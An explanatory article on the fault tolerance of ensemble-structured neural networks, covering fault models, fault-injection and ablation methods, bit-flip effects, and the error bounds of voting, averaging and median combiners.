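# Fault tolerance of ensemble-structured neural networks

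## What is an ensemble-structured network, and what does it mean for one to tolerate a fault?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. An ensemble-structured network produces its output by combining several partly independent sub-networks. Sometimes engineers build this structure by training several networks and averaging their answers, and sometimes it arises from the way the layers of a single network connect. In both cases, people commonly expect the network to keep working when part of it breaks, because the intact parts will compensate. They may do so through passive redundancy, where they carry on exactly as before and their contributions are enough, or through self-repair, where they change what they contribute.

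### From single neurons to sub-networks

The units of a network, its neurons, stand in layers. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. In symbols, neuron j produces

x_j = φ(Σ_i w_ji x_i + θ_j),

where w_ji is the weight on the link from neuron i, θ_j the bias and φ the activation function. Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, draw a small case with three inputs, four neurons in a middle or "hidden" layer, and two outputs. Counting biases, it has 26 weights; a large language model has many billions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, the classical training method makes no attempt to produce a network that can survive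 damage.

An ensemble in the narrow sense consists of several complete networks, called members, trained separately on the same task. A combiner turns the members' outputs into a single output by voting, averaging or weighting. The members exchange nothing while they run, so a fault in one does not change what the others compute.

A residual network is a single network with a bypass, called a residual connection, around each layer. The connection adds the layer's input to its output, so a layer that computes f(x) passes on x + f(x). If the layer fails and f(x) becomes zero, x still reaches the next layer. The final signal is the original input plus everything the layers added, so some researchers view the network as an ensemble of many paths. However, its parts are less independent than the members of a true ensemble, because damage to an early layer changes the sum that every later layer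 receives as input.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a design common among the largest language models, a layer contains several sub-networks (the experts) and a small router. For each piece of input, the router scores the experts and activates only a few, say two out of eight, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of those two experts' outputs. If one of the two fails, the six idle experts help only if the router sends the input to one of them instead, so the layer has less redundancy at any moment than its number of experts suggests.

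### Faults, failures and how much error is tolerable

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard vocabulary for dependable computing, which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken link or a changed bit in memory. An error is the resulting wrong internal state. A failure occurs only when the service the user receives deviates from correct service. A fault can lie dormant, and many errors never reach the output. A corrupted weight, for example, does no harm on an input for which the neuron feeding it outputs zero. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures while faults are present.

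Applying this to a neural network requires some standard of correctness, and that is awkward, because an intact network also makes mistakes. One solution is to take the intact network itself as the standard. In the definition that Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, use, a network N is ε-fault tolerant if

‖N(x) − N_fault(x)‖ ≤ ε

for inputs x from the training data, where N_fault is the same network with the fault in it. The outputs of the two may differ by at most ε, and ε = 0 means complete tolerance. Under this definition a network that gives the same wrong answer before and after the fault counts as tolerant.

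El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, measure against the true function that the network should approximate. Suppose the intact network stays within ε′ of the truth and the application needs only a looser accuracy ε. The gap between them is what faults may use up. For a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons output values between 0 and 1 and fall to 0 when they crash, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that any N_fail neurons can crash as long as

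N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m,

where w_m is the largest weight leading to the output. The argument is short: one crash removes at most w_m from the output, so N_fail crashes remove at most N_fail × w_m, and in the worst case that loss adds to the error already there. With ε = 0.10, ε′ = 0.02 and w_m = 0.01, the network can lose eight neurons, whichever eight they are. The bound is also tight, since an adversary could kill the most heavily weighted neurons and choose an input on which they were all outputting nearly 1.

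The type of fault matters as much as the number. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that no network can tolerate even one broken neuron if that neuron can send arbitrary values of unlimited size instead of zero. A claim of fault tolerance is therefore definite only if it comes with a fault model, a statement of which components can fail and how.

Tolerance of every possible set of crashes is hard to guarantee, but a weaker definition covers crashes that happen at random. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) defines a network as (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if, over random inputs and random crashes, the probability that the output error reaches ε is at most δ. A network can meet this definition and still have a few neurons whose loss would cause a very large error, provided that those neurons seldom fail.

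### Four outcomes of one fault

Suppose a network flags an email as spam when its score exceeds 5, and the score is the sum of the outputs of three sub-networks, A, B and C. Each outputs 3 for an obvious piece of spam, for a total of 9, and 2 for a borderline one, for a total of 6. If C breaks and outputs 0, the obvious spam still scores 6 and is flagged, but the borderline one scores 4 and is missed.

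| Situation | A | B | C | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam, no fault | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes |
| Fault masked | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | yes |
| Borderline spam, no fault | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| Same fault, borderline spam | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | no |
| Self-repair, obvious spam | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| Detection and restoration, obvious spam | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | yes |

When the fault is masked, A and B work as before and the verdict doesn't change. The network has tolerated the fault completely if we measure by the verdict, even though its score is off by 3. Published claims of robustness can differ solely because of this choice of measure.

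Gradual degradation comes from the same mechanism. A and B still work as before, but their contributions are no longer enough on borderline emails. Over thousands of emails, the filter gets the clear cases right but lets some borderline spam through, so accuracy falls but does not collapse. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, reserve "fault tolerance" for proper operation despite a fault and use "graceful degradation" for performance that is reduced but still acceptable. They also distinguish both from robustness to noisy input. For example, a filter that handles misspelled emails well may still perform badly when a neuron fails.

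Self-repair is possible only if removing C can affect A and B. Separate ensemble members do not affect one another while they run. In a residual network, removing C changes the input to later layers, which can change their contributions, and researchers have measured such changes in language models. In the table, A and B each rise to 4, so losing C's contribution of 3 lowers the score by only 1. The change is not guaranteed to help, and A and B could just as easily drop to 2. Avižienis and colleagues list "self-repair" as a synonym for fault tolerance, which is much broader than the change in intact parts' contributions described here.

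The last possibility is that a monitor detects that C has gone silent and the system responds. It might reload C's weights from a clean copy, or drop C and multiply the remaining score by 3/2, which also gives 9. Duddu and colleagues classify detection, relearning and self-repair as active tolerance. They judge that passive methods generally do better, because active ones need extra machinery to find the fault and cannot cover every case. But Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a progressive loss of redundancy until the loss is fatal. In the example, users who see only obvious spam notice nothing when C fails. When B fails as well, the score drops to 3 and the filter stops working. Practical systems that mask faults therefore usually detect them too.

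These cases can't be distinguished from the final output alone. A score of 9 after the fault might mean that C has been restored, or that A and B have each risen to 4.5. An experimenter also has to measure each part's direct effect, which is what the part itself adds to the output, on the same input before and after the fault. If the direct effects of A and B have not changed, any survival is passive, and testing many inputs with increasing numbers of faults will show whether the network is masking or degrading. If their direct effects have changed while their weights have stayed the same, and the change offsets part of the loss, the network has undergone self-repair. A restored C, or a combiner with new settings, points to detection and recovery.

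A recent experiment shows that passive redundancy can reduce the effect of faults, and that the result depends heavily on the combiner. Gleyo and Girau (2026), in *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks*, trained spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, to predict quantities such as the energy needs of a building. One version had a single output neuron, and the other had 50, each tuned to a different range of values, with a decoder that combined them by finding the value that best matched all 50 at once. With a tenth of the neurons dead, the typical error on the building data rose from 0.84 to 4.82 in the first version and from 0.55 to 1.21 in the second, with no retraining or fault detection. On house prices, the larger output layer brought no benefit (0.91 against 0.88). A simpler decoder that picked the most active output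 neuron did poorly in most configurations when neurons got stuck firing, because a single stuck output neuron can then determine the answer permanently.

### The claim that neural networks are fault tolerant by nature

The idea that the architecture provides fault tolerance automatically is about as old as the modern field. *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network that works as a memory and can recover a whole item from a fragment of it. According to the abstract, the network's collective properties are "only weakly sensitive" to the failure of individual devices. Others reasoned by analogy with the brain, which constantly loses cells without losing particular memories. If a network spreads its knowledge over many units, no single unit should be essential.

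Early results were mixed. Kulakov and colleagues report that Mozer could remove units without harming performance, and that Tai found Hopfield's model could withstand losses of up to 40%. Von Seelen and Mallot, however, doubted that redundancy provides a reserve, because they thought a network already uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time. Phatak and Koren (1992), in *Fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets for classification tasks*, built fault-tolerant networks by replicating hidden units and found that complete tolerance requires significant redundancy.

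Mehrotra and colleagues examined well-known published networks and found that losing a single node or link could make some of them fail. One of these, with six inputs and two hidden neurons, had learned to recognize symmetric strings. Losing one node was catastrophic, even after they added hidden neurons and trained the larger network in the usual way, because ordinary training had not arranged the spare neurons to back one another up.

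*Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) is the most systematic reply. Piuri trained networks of three and five layers to sort patterns into six classes, then injected errors into single connections or whole neurons. Errors in connections had little effect, but an error in one neuron often caused substantial misclassification, even in networks larger than the task required. Adding neurons did not reliably help. When the fault was in the first layer of a three-layer network, the error rose again in the largest networks, although a larger first layer did help in five-layer networks.

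Piuri then retrained the damaged networks. Retraining repairs a network by changing its weights, so it differs from self-repair in a running network. It almost eliminated the effect of faulty connections, but some of the effect of faulty neurons remained. The remaining effect was greatest in the output layer, where no other neuron can take over for a faulty one.

Some algebra in the same work explains why learning cannot always succeed. Take a layer of H neurons and cut out neuron j. The next layer will receive exactly what it received before only if the changes ω_kh to the surviving weights satisfy

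Σ_{h≠j} ω_kh x_h = w_kj x_j

for every neuron k in the next layer and every input pattern. With K neurons in the next layer and P patterns, that makes PK equations in (H − 1)K unknowns. Once the patterns outnumber the surviving neurons, an exact solution exists only if the lost neuron's outputs across all the patterns happen to be a weighted sum of the survivors' outputs. In other words, the survivors must already carry the missing information in some form. Later layers might still correct what this layer cannot, but Piuri found those conditions too complex to solve for any but very simple networks, and relied on simulation.

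Piuri's three-layer networks ranged from the smallest that could do the task to about twice that size, so the results refute the claim that tolerance is automatic but do not show how a network with billions of weights behaves. According to El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, a network with the minimum number of neurons for the required accuracy tolerates no crashes, and any tolerance in a larger network comes from its extra neurons. Their bound also suggests why extra neurons can fail to help, as in the symmetry network. The bound does not include the total number of neurons, so extra neurons increase tolerance only if they make the network more accurate than it needs to be or spread the work so that the largest weight shrinks.

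## How do researchers make parts of a network fail?

Hardware faults are rare in normal use, so researchers cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection. They run a network on a set of inputs, corrupt one or more of its components, run it again on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and found gaps between the faults that existing tools simulate and the failures that occur in practice.

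### Faults in units, weights and memory

The simplest injected fault is a dead unit, whose output the experimenter fixes at zero. A stuck unit outputs some other constant, c, on every input. It adds a fixed amount, w × c, to the input of each neuron it feeds, where w is the weight of that connection. This has the same effect as changing those neurons' biases, so a unit stuck at a large value can do more harm than a dead one.

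Memory cells can also get stuck. In *FTT-NAS*, Ning, Ge and colleagues (2020) model this fault in resistive memory, which stores a weight as the electrical resistance of a cell. A cell stuck at high resistance turns the weight into 0, while one stuck at low resistance gives it the largest magnitude the hardware can represent and keeps its sign. If weights range from −2 to 2, a weight of 0.3 becomes either 0 or 2. The fault is common in this technology, and in one fabricated device almost 11% of the cells were stuck. When Ning and colleagues simulated stuck cells in 4% of the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier with residual connections, its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 64.8%.

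The usual fault model for conventional memory is the random bit flip, in which each stored bit flips independently with a small probability r, the bit error rate. A weight of Q bits then has at least one flipped bit with probability 1 − (1 − r)^Q, which is close to rQ when r is small. Ten million 32-bit weights occupy 320 million bits, so at a rate of 10^-7 about 32 of them flip.

Arithmetic circuits can also fail, and a result is more likely to be wrong when it takes more operations to compute. An image network typically slides a small filter over its input and adds up the products at each position. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels needs about 576 additions for each value. Ning and colleagues estimate that if each addition has its own circuit, the result is about 576 times as likely to be wrong as a single addition.

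Researchers also add noise to weights, making many of them slightly wrong. This imitates the small errors engineers make when setting resistive cells. *GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025), a software tool for injecting faults into language models, adds random noise to a chosen fraction of a layer's weights. Noise is a milder fault than a flipped bit that causes one enormous error, because small independent errors partly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs.

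Faults also differ in how long they last. A soft error, for example from a cosmic-ray particle, changes a bit without damaging the circuit, while a hard error is physical damage. If a soft error occurs in a calculation, it spoils one result, and repeating the calculation corrects it. A soft error in a stored weight affects every input until someone reloads the weight, and further errors accumulate in the meantime. A fault can therefore be called "transient" because of its cause even though its effect persists.

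Any of these faults can be random or deliberately chosen, and deliberately chosen ones can do far more damage. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), 100 random flips in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the attack searches for the most damaging bits. Some attacks need less detailed knowledge of the network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes one that picks bits at random, but only from the small part of memory that holds high-precision numbers.

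### Deleted layers and failed members

To delete a layer from a residual network, an experimenter sets the layer's contribution to zero and leaves the residual connection in place. In a network without such connections, zeroing a layer cuts the only path from input to output, so the experimenter would have to join the neighbouring layers directly, which works only if their sizes match. In language models, experimenters often delete parts smaller than a layer, commonly attention heads, which are sub-networks that move information between positions in a text.

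A whole ensemble member can fail by stopping or by giving a wrong answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for these two outcomes. A detected unrecoverable error stops the program, while silent data corruption lets it finish with a wrong output and no warning.

This difference affects the combiner's output. Suppose five members each estimate a quantity at 10. If one crashes, the combiner can average the other four and still get 10, but if one returns 100, the average of all five is 28. To leave out a crashed member, the combiner must detect the crash, and it needs a time limit because a program that hangs sends no error message.

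Stopping is a common failure. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed graphics processors (GPUs) to a neutron beam and saw more crashes and hangs than silent errors in every configuration. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a review of 139 papers which found that research has still concentrated on silent errors. A member can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its circuits. Yu and colleagues report that ChatGPT had 173 outages in 2023.

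### What one flipped bit does

The effect of a bit flip depends on how the computer writes numbers. The common 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a number f between 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0, because 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit adds 2^-23 to f and changes the weight by only about 6 × 10^-8.

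| Bit that flips | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^-20 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The effect of a bit flip depends as much on the stored value as on the bit's position. A weight of 2 has the exponent 10000000, so flipping its top exponent bit turns the weight into 0. Most trained weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them enormous. Chai and colleagues traced one such jump in a language model's calculations, from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) found that flipping a given bit in a given layer of a small image classifier hardly affected accuracy for some stored values and reduced it sharply for others.

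An average over random flips can hide these rare, severe failures. Suppose a ten-class classifier is right 90% of the time, drops to 10% (chance) if the top exponent bit of any weight flips, and is unaffected if any of the other 31 bits flips. The average accuracy after one random flip is 90 − 80/32 = 87.5%, which looks like a small loss in every run, when in fact 31 runs out of 32 lose nothing and the remaining one drops to 10%.

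The median shows even less, since it stays at 90% in this example. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, up to 64 random flips left the median accuracy almost unchanged on most of the ten networks, yet one of them, DS-CNN, fell to random guessing in a third of its runs. Studies that report averages or medians should therefore also give the share of runs that collapsed.

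Number formats also explain some apparent contradictions between studies. In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments. Accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10^-7 in one, but held until 10^-5 in the other. They judge both results correct and attribute the difference mainly to how each experiment encoded its numbers. For instance, in an 8-bit integer format that covers −2 to 2, no single bit flip can change a weight by more than 2.

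### From software to particle beams

Researchers can inject faults at several levels, from the program that runs the network down to the silicon. Injecting them at lower levels is generally more realistic and more expensive.

Software tools such as PyTorchFI and TensorFI inject faults by changing weights or activations (the outputs of units) while the network runs. They need no special hardware, so engineers can use them before the final chip exists. Testing every possible fault can still take too many injections. For the activations of the very small network ResNet8, Bires and colleagues needed 9.4 million injections to cover every case. An established sampling method needed 740,354 injections and a little over seven hours. Their own method groups values by how much a bit flip would change them and concentrates the injections on groups that are common and hard to predict. It needed 34,934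 injections and 28 minutes, and its estimates stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive result.

Testing combinations of faults is even harder. Huang and colleagues calculate that finding the five most fragile of 153 layers by trying every set of five would take 654 million experiments, or about 420 years at 20 seconds each.

A tool called NVBitFI flips bits in a real GPU's registers as it executes instructions. Chai and colleagues used it on six language models, and their main experiments took about 1,750 GPU-hours. This method is more realistic than editing weights in software, which cannot produce errors from corrupted memory addresses, as when the GPU writes a correct number to the wrong place. Such errors made up 11% of the 200 silent errors that they traced.

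Circuit-level simulation models the chip register by register. It shows exactly how a fault spreads, including disruptions to the order of execution that software injection misses, but it is extremely slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that evaluating one configuration of matrix multiplication, the basic operation of these networks, would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. As a compromise, *ENFOR-SA* (2026) simulates only the affected part of the chip in detail and runs the rest of the network in software, which was 569 times faster on average than simulating the full chip. Engineers can also load the circuit design onto a reconfigurable chip and inject faults there, though this setup is hard to adapt to other designs.

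A particle beam comes closest to natural conditions because it can strike any part of the device. In the experiments by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, the neutron flux was hundreds of millions of times the level on the ground, and the tests represented more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Beam time is scarce, however. The tests in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) took several days to collect a little over fifteen hours of effective exposure, and the estimates had wide error bars because only one GPU was in the beam. A beam also reveals little about what happened inside the chip, so *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) used simulation instead.

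A network that survives single-bit flips in software may fail much more often on real hardware. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults into YOLOv3, a network that detects objects in images, and found that single-bit flips seldom changed what it detected. They then used a mixture of faults that included corrupting 32 parallel calculations at once, as can happen when a particle hits circuitry that those calculations share. With 32-bit numbers, the rate of errors that changed the detections was 8.66 times as high as with single-bit flips, and close to the rate measured in a particle beam. The match with the beam is less certain than the ratio, because the injections used only images that had already led to such errors in the beam.

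### Replacing a component's output

Ablation came into wide use as a way to find out what a component contributes, rather than to test fault tolerance. The experimenter runs the network on an input and records the result, then runs it again on the same input, this time replacing the component's output with another value and letting the later layers compute as usual. The difference between the two results measures the component's importance.

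Researchers commonly replace a component's output in one of three ways. Suppose a component outputs 4, 5, 6 and 9 on four inputs, and we ablate it on the fourth. Zero ablation replaces the 9 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over the four inputs, 6. Resample ablation replaces it with the output on another input, say 4, and then repeats the run with 5 and with 6. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts because a single replacement gives a noisy result.

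Mean and resample ablation can give different results because mean ablation averages the component's outputs before the later layers run, while resample ablation averages the effects afterwards. Suppose a later unit subtracts 5 from its input and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 4 when it receives the component's original output of 9, 0 under zero ablation, and 1 under mean ablation. Under resample ablation, it outputs 0, 0 and 1 in the three runs, an average of one third.

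Zero is the unusual value here because the component never outputs anything below 4. Its output consists of an average part, 6, and a part that varies with the input. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The average part was always present during training, so later layers may depend on it as they would on a bias. In a residual network, zeroing the component can therefore shift the sum that later layers receive outside its normal range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even a component that is irrelevant to the task can disturb relevant ones in this way.

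Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how large the distortion can be. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", the insertion of a value that misleads later layers. To minimize spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from inserting the zero rather than from losing information.

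Resampling only partly solves the problem of unnatural states. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled method, because every replacement is a value the component really produces. But the other components still carry information about the original input, so the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both belong to it, but taking one coordinate from each gives (r, r), which lies outside. In the experiments in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024), resampling usually did the most damage, while the least damaging method varied from model to model.

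The right method depends on the research question. Mean ablation suits researchers who want to know what information a component carries. Zero ablation is better suited to studying fault tolerance, because a dead circuit does not output its average, and the resulting disturbance is part of the damage. Since the choice can change the conclusion, some researchers repeat their experiments with another method, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat all three methods as uncalibrated doses of a single intervention.

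### What to ask of a result

The results of a fault experiment depend partly on which parts of the network the experimenter exposes to faults. Howard flipped bits in ten layers of GPT-2 and found a significant effect in only one. However, the tool flips only fraction bits, which can change a weight by at most half its value, so the experiment did not test the exponent bits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* tested six convolutional networks in which at least 90% of the bits belonged to 8-bit integers, so random flips mostly landed where they did little harm. When the flips struck only the high-precision numbers, 32 or fewer were enough to reduce each network to guessing in at least 89.8% of runs.

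An experiment with few trials can miss rare failures. Howard repeated each test 30 times. If a fault caused collapse in one case out of twenty, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no collapse in 30 trials. Estimating a single failure rate to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, can take about 16,600 random fault injections.

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's output text, even a single word fragment, while Ning and colleagues count only changes to a classifier's top choice. For one older object detector in the beam experiments, with memory error correction switched off, 8% of the silent errors altered what it detected. Counting all the silent errors, rather than only those that altered detections, would therefore give an error rate about twelve times as high for the same faults.

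Finally, studies differ in whether researchers retrain the network and what they know about the faults when they do. Engineers can test a chip, map its stuck cells and retrain the network around them, as Piuri did with faulty connections and neurons. They can also inject random faults during training so that the network copes with defects in unknown locations. Ning and colleagues consider unknown defects much harder to defend against, but a network that tolerates them can go onto any chip of that type without retraining.

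## How many failed members can voting or averaging absorb?

Triple modular redundancy (TMR), the classic way to mask a broken component, runs three identical copies and takes a majority vote on their outputs. If one copy breaks, the other two outvote it. Separately trained networks can vote in the same way, but they also make mistakes when nothing is broken, which reduces the number of broken members the vote can tolerate. Tolerance falls further if members tend to fail on the same inputs.

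### Majority votes

Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is right if all three members are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the two, each with probability p²(1 − p), so the vote is right with probability

R = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If three members are each independently right with probability p = 0.9, their majority vote is right with probability R = 2.430 − 1.458 = 0.972, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The gain over a single member is R − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Three members that are each right 40% of the time produce a vote that is right only 35.2% of the time, and a larger ensemble of such members does even worse. Voting tolerates weaker members on questions with many possible answers,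 because wrong members often disagree with one another and the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

The combiner can fail too. If it works with probability v, the whole system is right with probability vR. With p = 0.9, three members are more reliable than one only if v is above about 0.926.

In the formula, p includes both ordinary mistakes and faults. To see how many broken members a vote can absorb, suppose that broken members always vote for the wrong answer and that each intact member is right 90% of the time.

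| Members | None broken | One broken | Two broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.729 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.919 |

If one of three members is broken, both intact members have to be right, which happens 81% of the time, so the ensemble does worse than a single intact network. An ensemble needs five members to absorb one such fault and still beat a single network, and seven to absorb two. The common engineering rule that 2f + 1 copies mask f faults holds only if the intact copies never err. In TMR they never do, provided that correctness means matching the intact network's output.

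A broken member that votes at random does less harm. Half the time it happens to be right, and the vote then needs only one of the two intact members. The other half of the time it needs both. The vote is right with probability

½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½p² = p,

exactly the same as a single member. Switching off the broken member and tossing a coin whenever the other two disagree gives the same result. In both cases the ensemble has lost all the benefit of voting, but it is no worse than one network.

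### Averages and medians

If the members output numbers, the ensemble can average these outputs instead of voting. If one of N members is off by e and the rest are right, the average is off by e/N. An application that can accept an error of ε therefore tolerates a single faulty member as long as e is at most Nε.

Averaging reduces a member's error but doesn't remove it, so a large enough error in one member can overturn the prediction of an averaged ensemble of any size. If a flipped exponent bit causes an error of 10^38 in one member's output, the average of a thousand members is still off by 10^35.

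As long as fewer than half the members are corrupted, the median (the middle value when the outputs are sorted) lies within the range of the intact outputs, however extreme the corrupted ones are. Suppose f of 2f + 1 members are corrupted. At most f outputs can be below the median, so it cannot be larger than all f + 1 intact outputs. By the same argument, it cannot be smaller than all of them.

For example, if five members output 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10. If the two lowest members fail and output 1,000 instead, the median moves to 12, which is a worse estimate but still comes from an intact member. If a third member also fails and outputs 1,000, the median becomes 1,000.

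When no members have failed, the median is somewhat less accurate than the average because it uses only the order of most outputs, not their exact values. If the members' errors follow a normal distribution, a large ensemble that uses the median needs about 57% more members to be as precise as one that uses the average.

Averaging can absorb some faults when the members are classifiers, because their outputs are usually probabilities. In an ensemble of N members, a faulty member that still outputs valid probabilities can move the average for any class by at most 1/N. It can lower the leading class and raise a rival by that much each, so f faulty members can close a gap of at most 2f/N. With five members and a leading class ahead by 0.6, one faulty member cannot change the result, but two might. Working systems also use other combiners, some of which weight their members.

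*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* describes a method that widens and retrains a network until the probability that its error exceeds ε is below one third, then runs several copies and takes the median of their outputs. The median can be off by more than ε only if at least half of the copies are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of copies if their faults are independent. Averaging would require far more copies for the same guarantee. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the method required 20 copies with 500 neurons in the first layer to keep the chance of an added error of 0.009 or more down to one in 100,000.

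### Crashed neurons in deep networks

Each layer of a network adds up the outputs of the previous layer's neurons much as a combiner would, although a neuron is not a complete member. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui showed that, with one hidden layer, the limit on how many neurons can go silent is the spare accuracy ε − ε′ divided by the largest output weight. They extended this limit to deeper networks and to neurons that produce wrong outputs.

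A single misbehaving neuron can make any network fail if it can send unlimited values, so fault tolerance requires a limit, C, on the error a faulty neuron can send onward. For a crashed neuron whose normal output lies between 0 and 1, C is 1. The network in the earlier example, which could lose eight neurons with 0.08 to spare, tolerates only two faulty ones if C is 4. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui justify the limit by the finite capacity of biological connections. In a digital network, the number format can set the limit.

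In a deep network, an error in one layer spreads through all the layers after it. A faulty neuron changes the total that each neuron in the next layer receives by at most C times the largest weight between the two layers. Each of those neurons then passes the change through its activation function, which multiplies it by at most K, the function's steepest slope. All of them send the result onward, so the error can grow at each layer by a factor of up to

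K × (number of intact neurons) × (largest incoming weight).

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add up these effects over all the layers. For a network with L layers, where f_l of the N_l neurons in layer l are faulty and w_l is the largest weight leading into layer l, the network stays within ε of the truth if

C × Σ_l [ f_l × K^(L−l) × w_(L+1) × Π_(m=l+1…L) (N_m − f_m) w_m ] ≤ ε − ε′.

Here w_(L+1) is the largest weight leading to the output. The product has one factor for each later layer the error passes through, and it equals 1 for a fault in the last layer. The formula limits how faults can be distributed across layers, because a neuron near the input can affect the result more or less than one near the output.

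An example network has layers of 100 neurons with a slope of at most 1/4, as for the common sigmoid function. Its largest weight is 0.1 between layers and 0.01 at the output, so the growth factor is 1/4 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5 per layer. A crash in the last layer changes the output by at most 0.01, and a crash one layer earlier by at most 0.025. If an extra error of 0.08 is acceptable, the network can lose eight neurons in the last layer or three in the layer before it. For a crash ten layers before the last, the formula gives a limit of about 95 on the change in output. This limit is not useful, because the output is a sum of 100 values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of at most 0.01, and cannot change by more than 1.

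If the largest weight between layers were 0.02, the factor would be 0.5, and the effect of a crash would halve at each layer. The bound is therefore useful in a deep network only if the weights or slopes are small. But El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) later found, in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, that digit-reading networks with very small slopes failed to learn the task.

The bound is loose because it combines several worst cases. It assumes that every connection has the largest weight, that every neuron is at the steepest point of its activation function, and that errors of opposite sign never cancel. But it covers every possible set of faulty neurons and every input. Testing could never do this, because a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10^40 ways. The guarantee also holds whatever caused the failures. A shared cause changes only the chance that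 more neurons fail than the guarantee allows.

To describe typical damage, El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the largest weight in each layer with the average absolute weight. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected error then stays within ε if

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / (C × w_av).

If the average output weight in the example is 0.004 instead of the maximum of 0.01, the limit for random crashes rises from eight to 20. This limit guarantees only the average error over random sets of crashes and all inputs, so an unlucky set can still cause a larger error.

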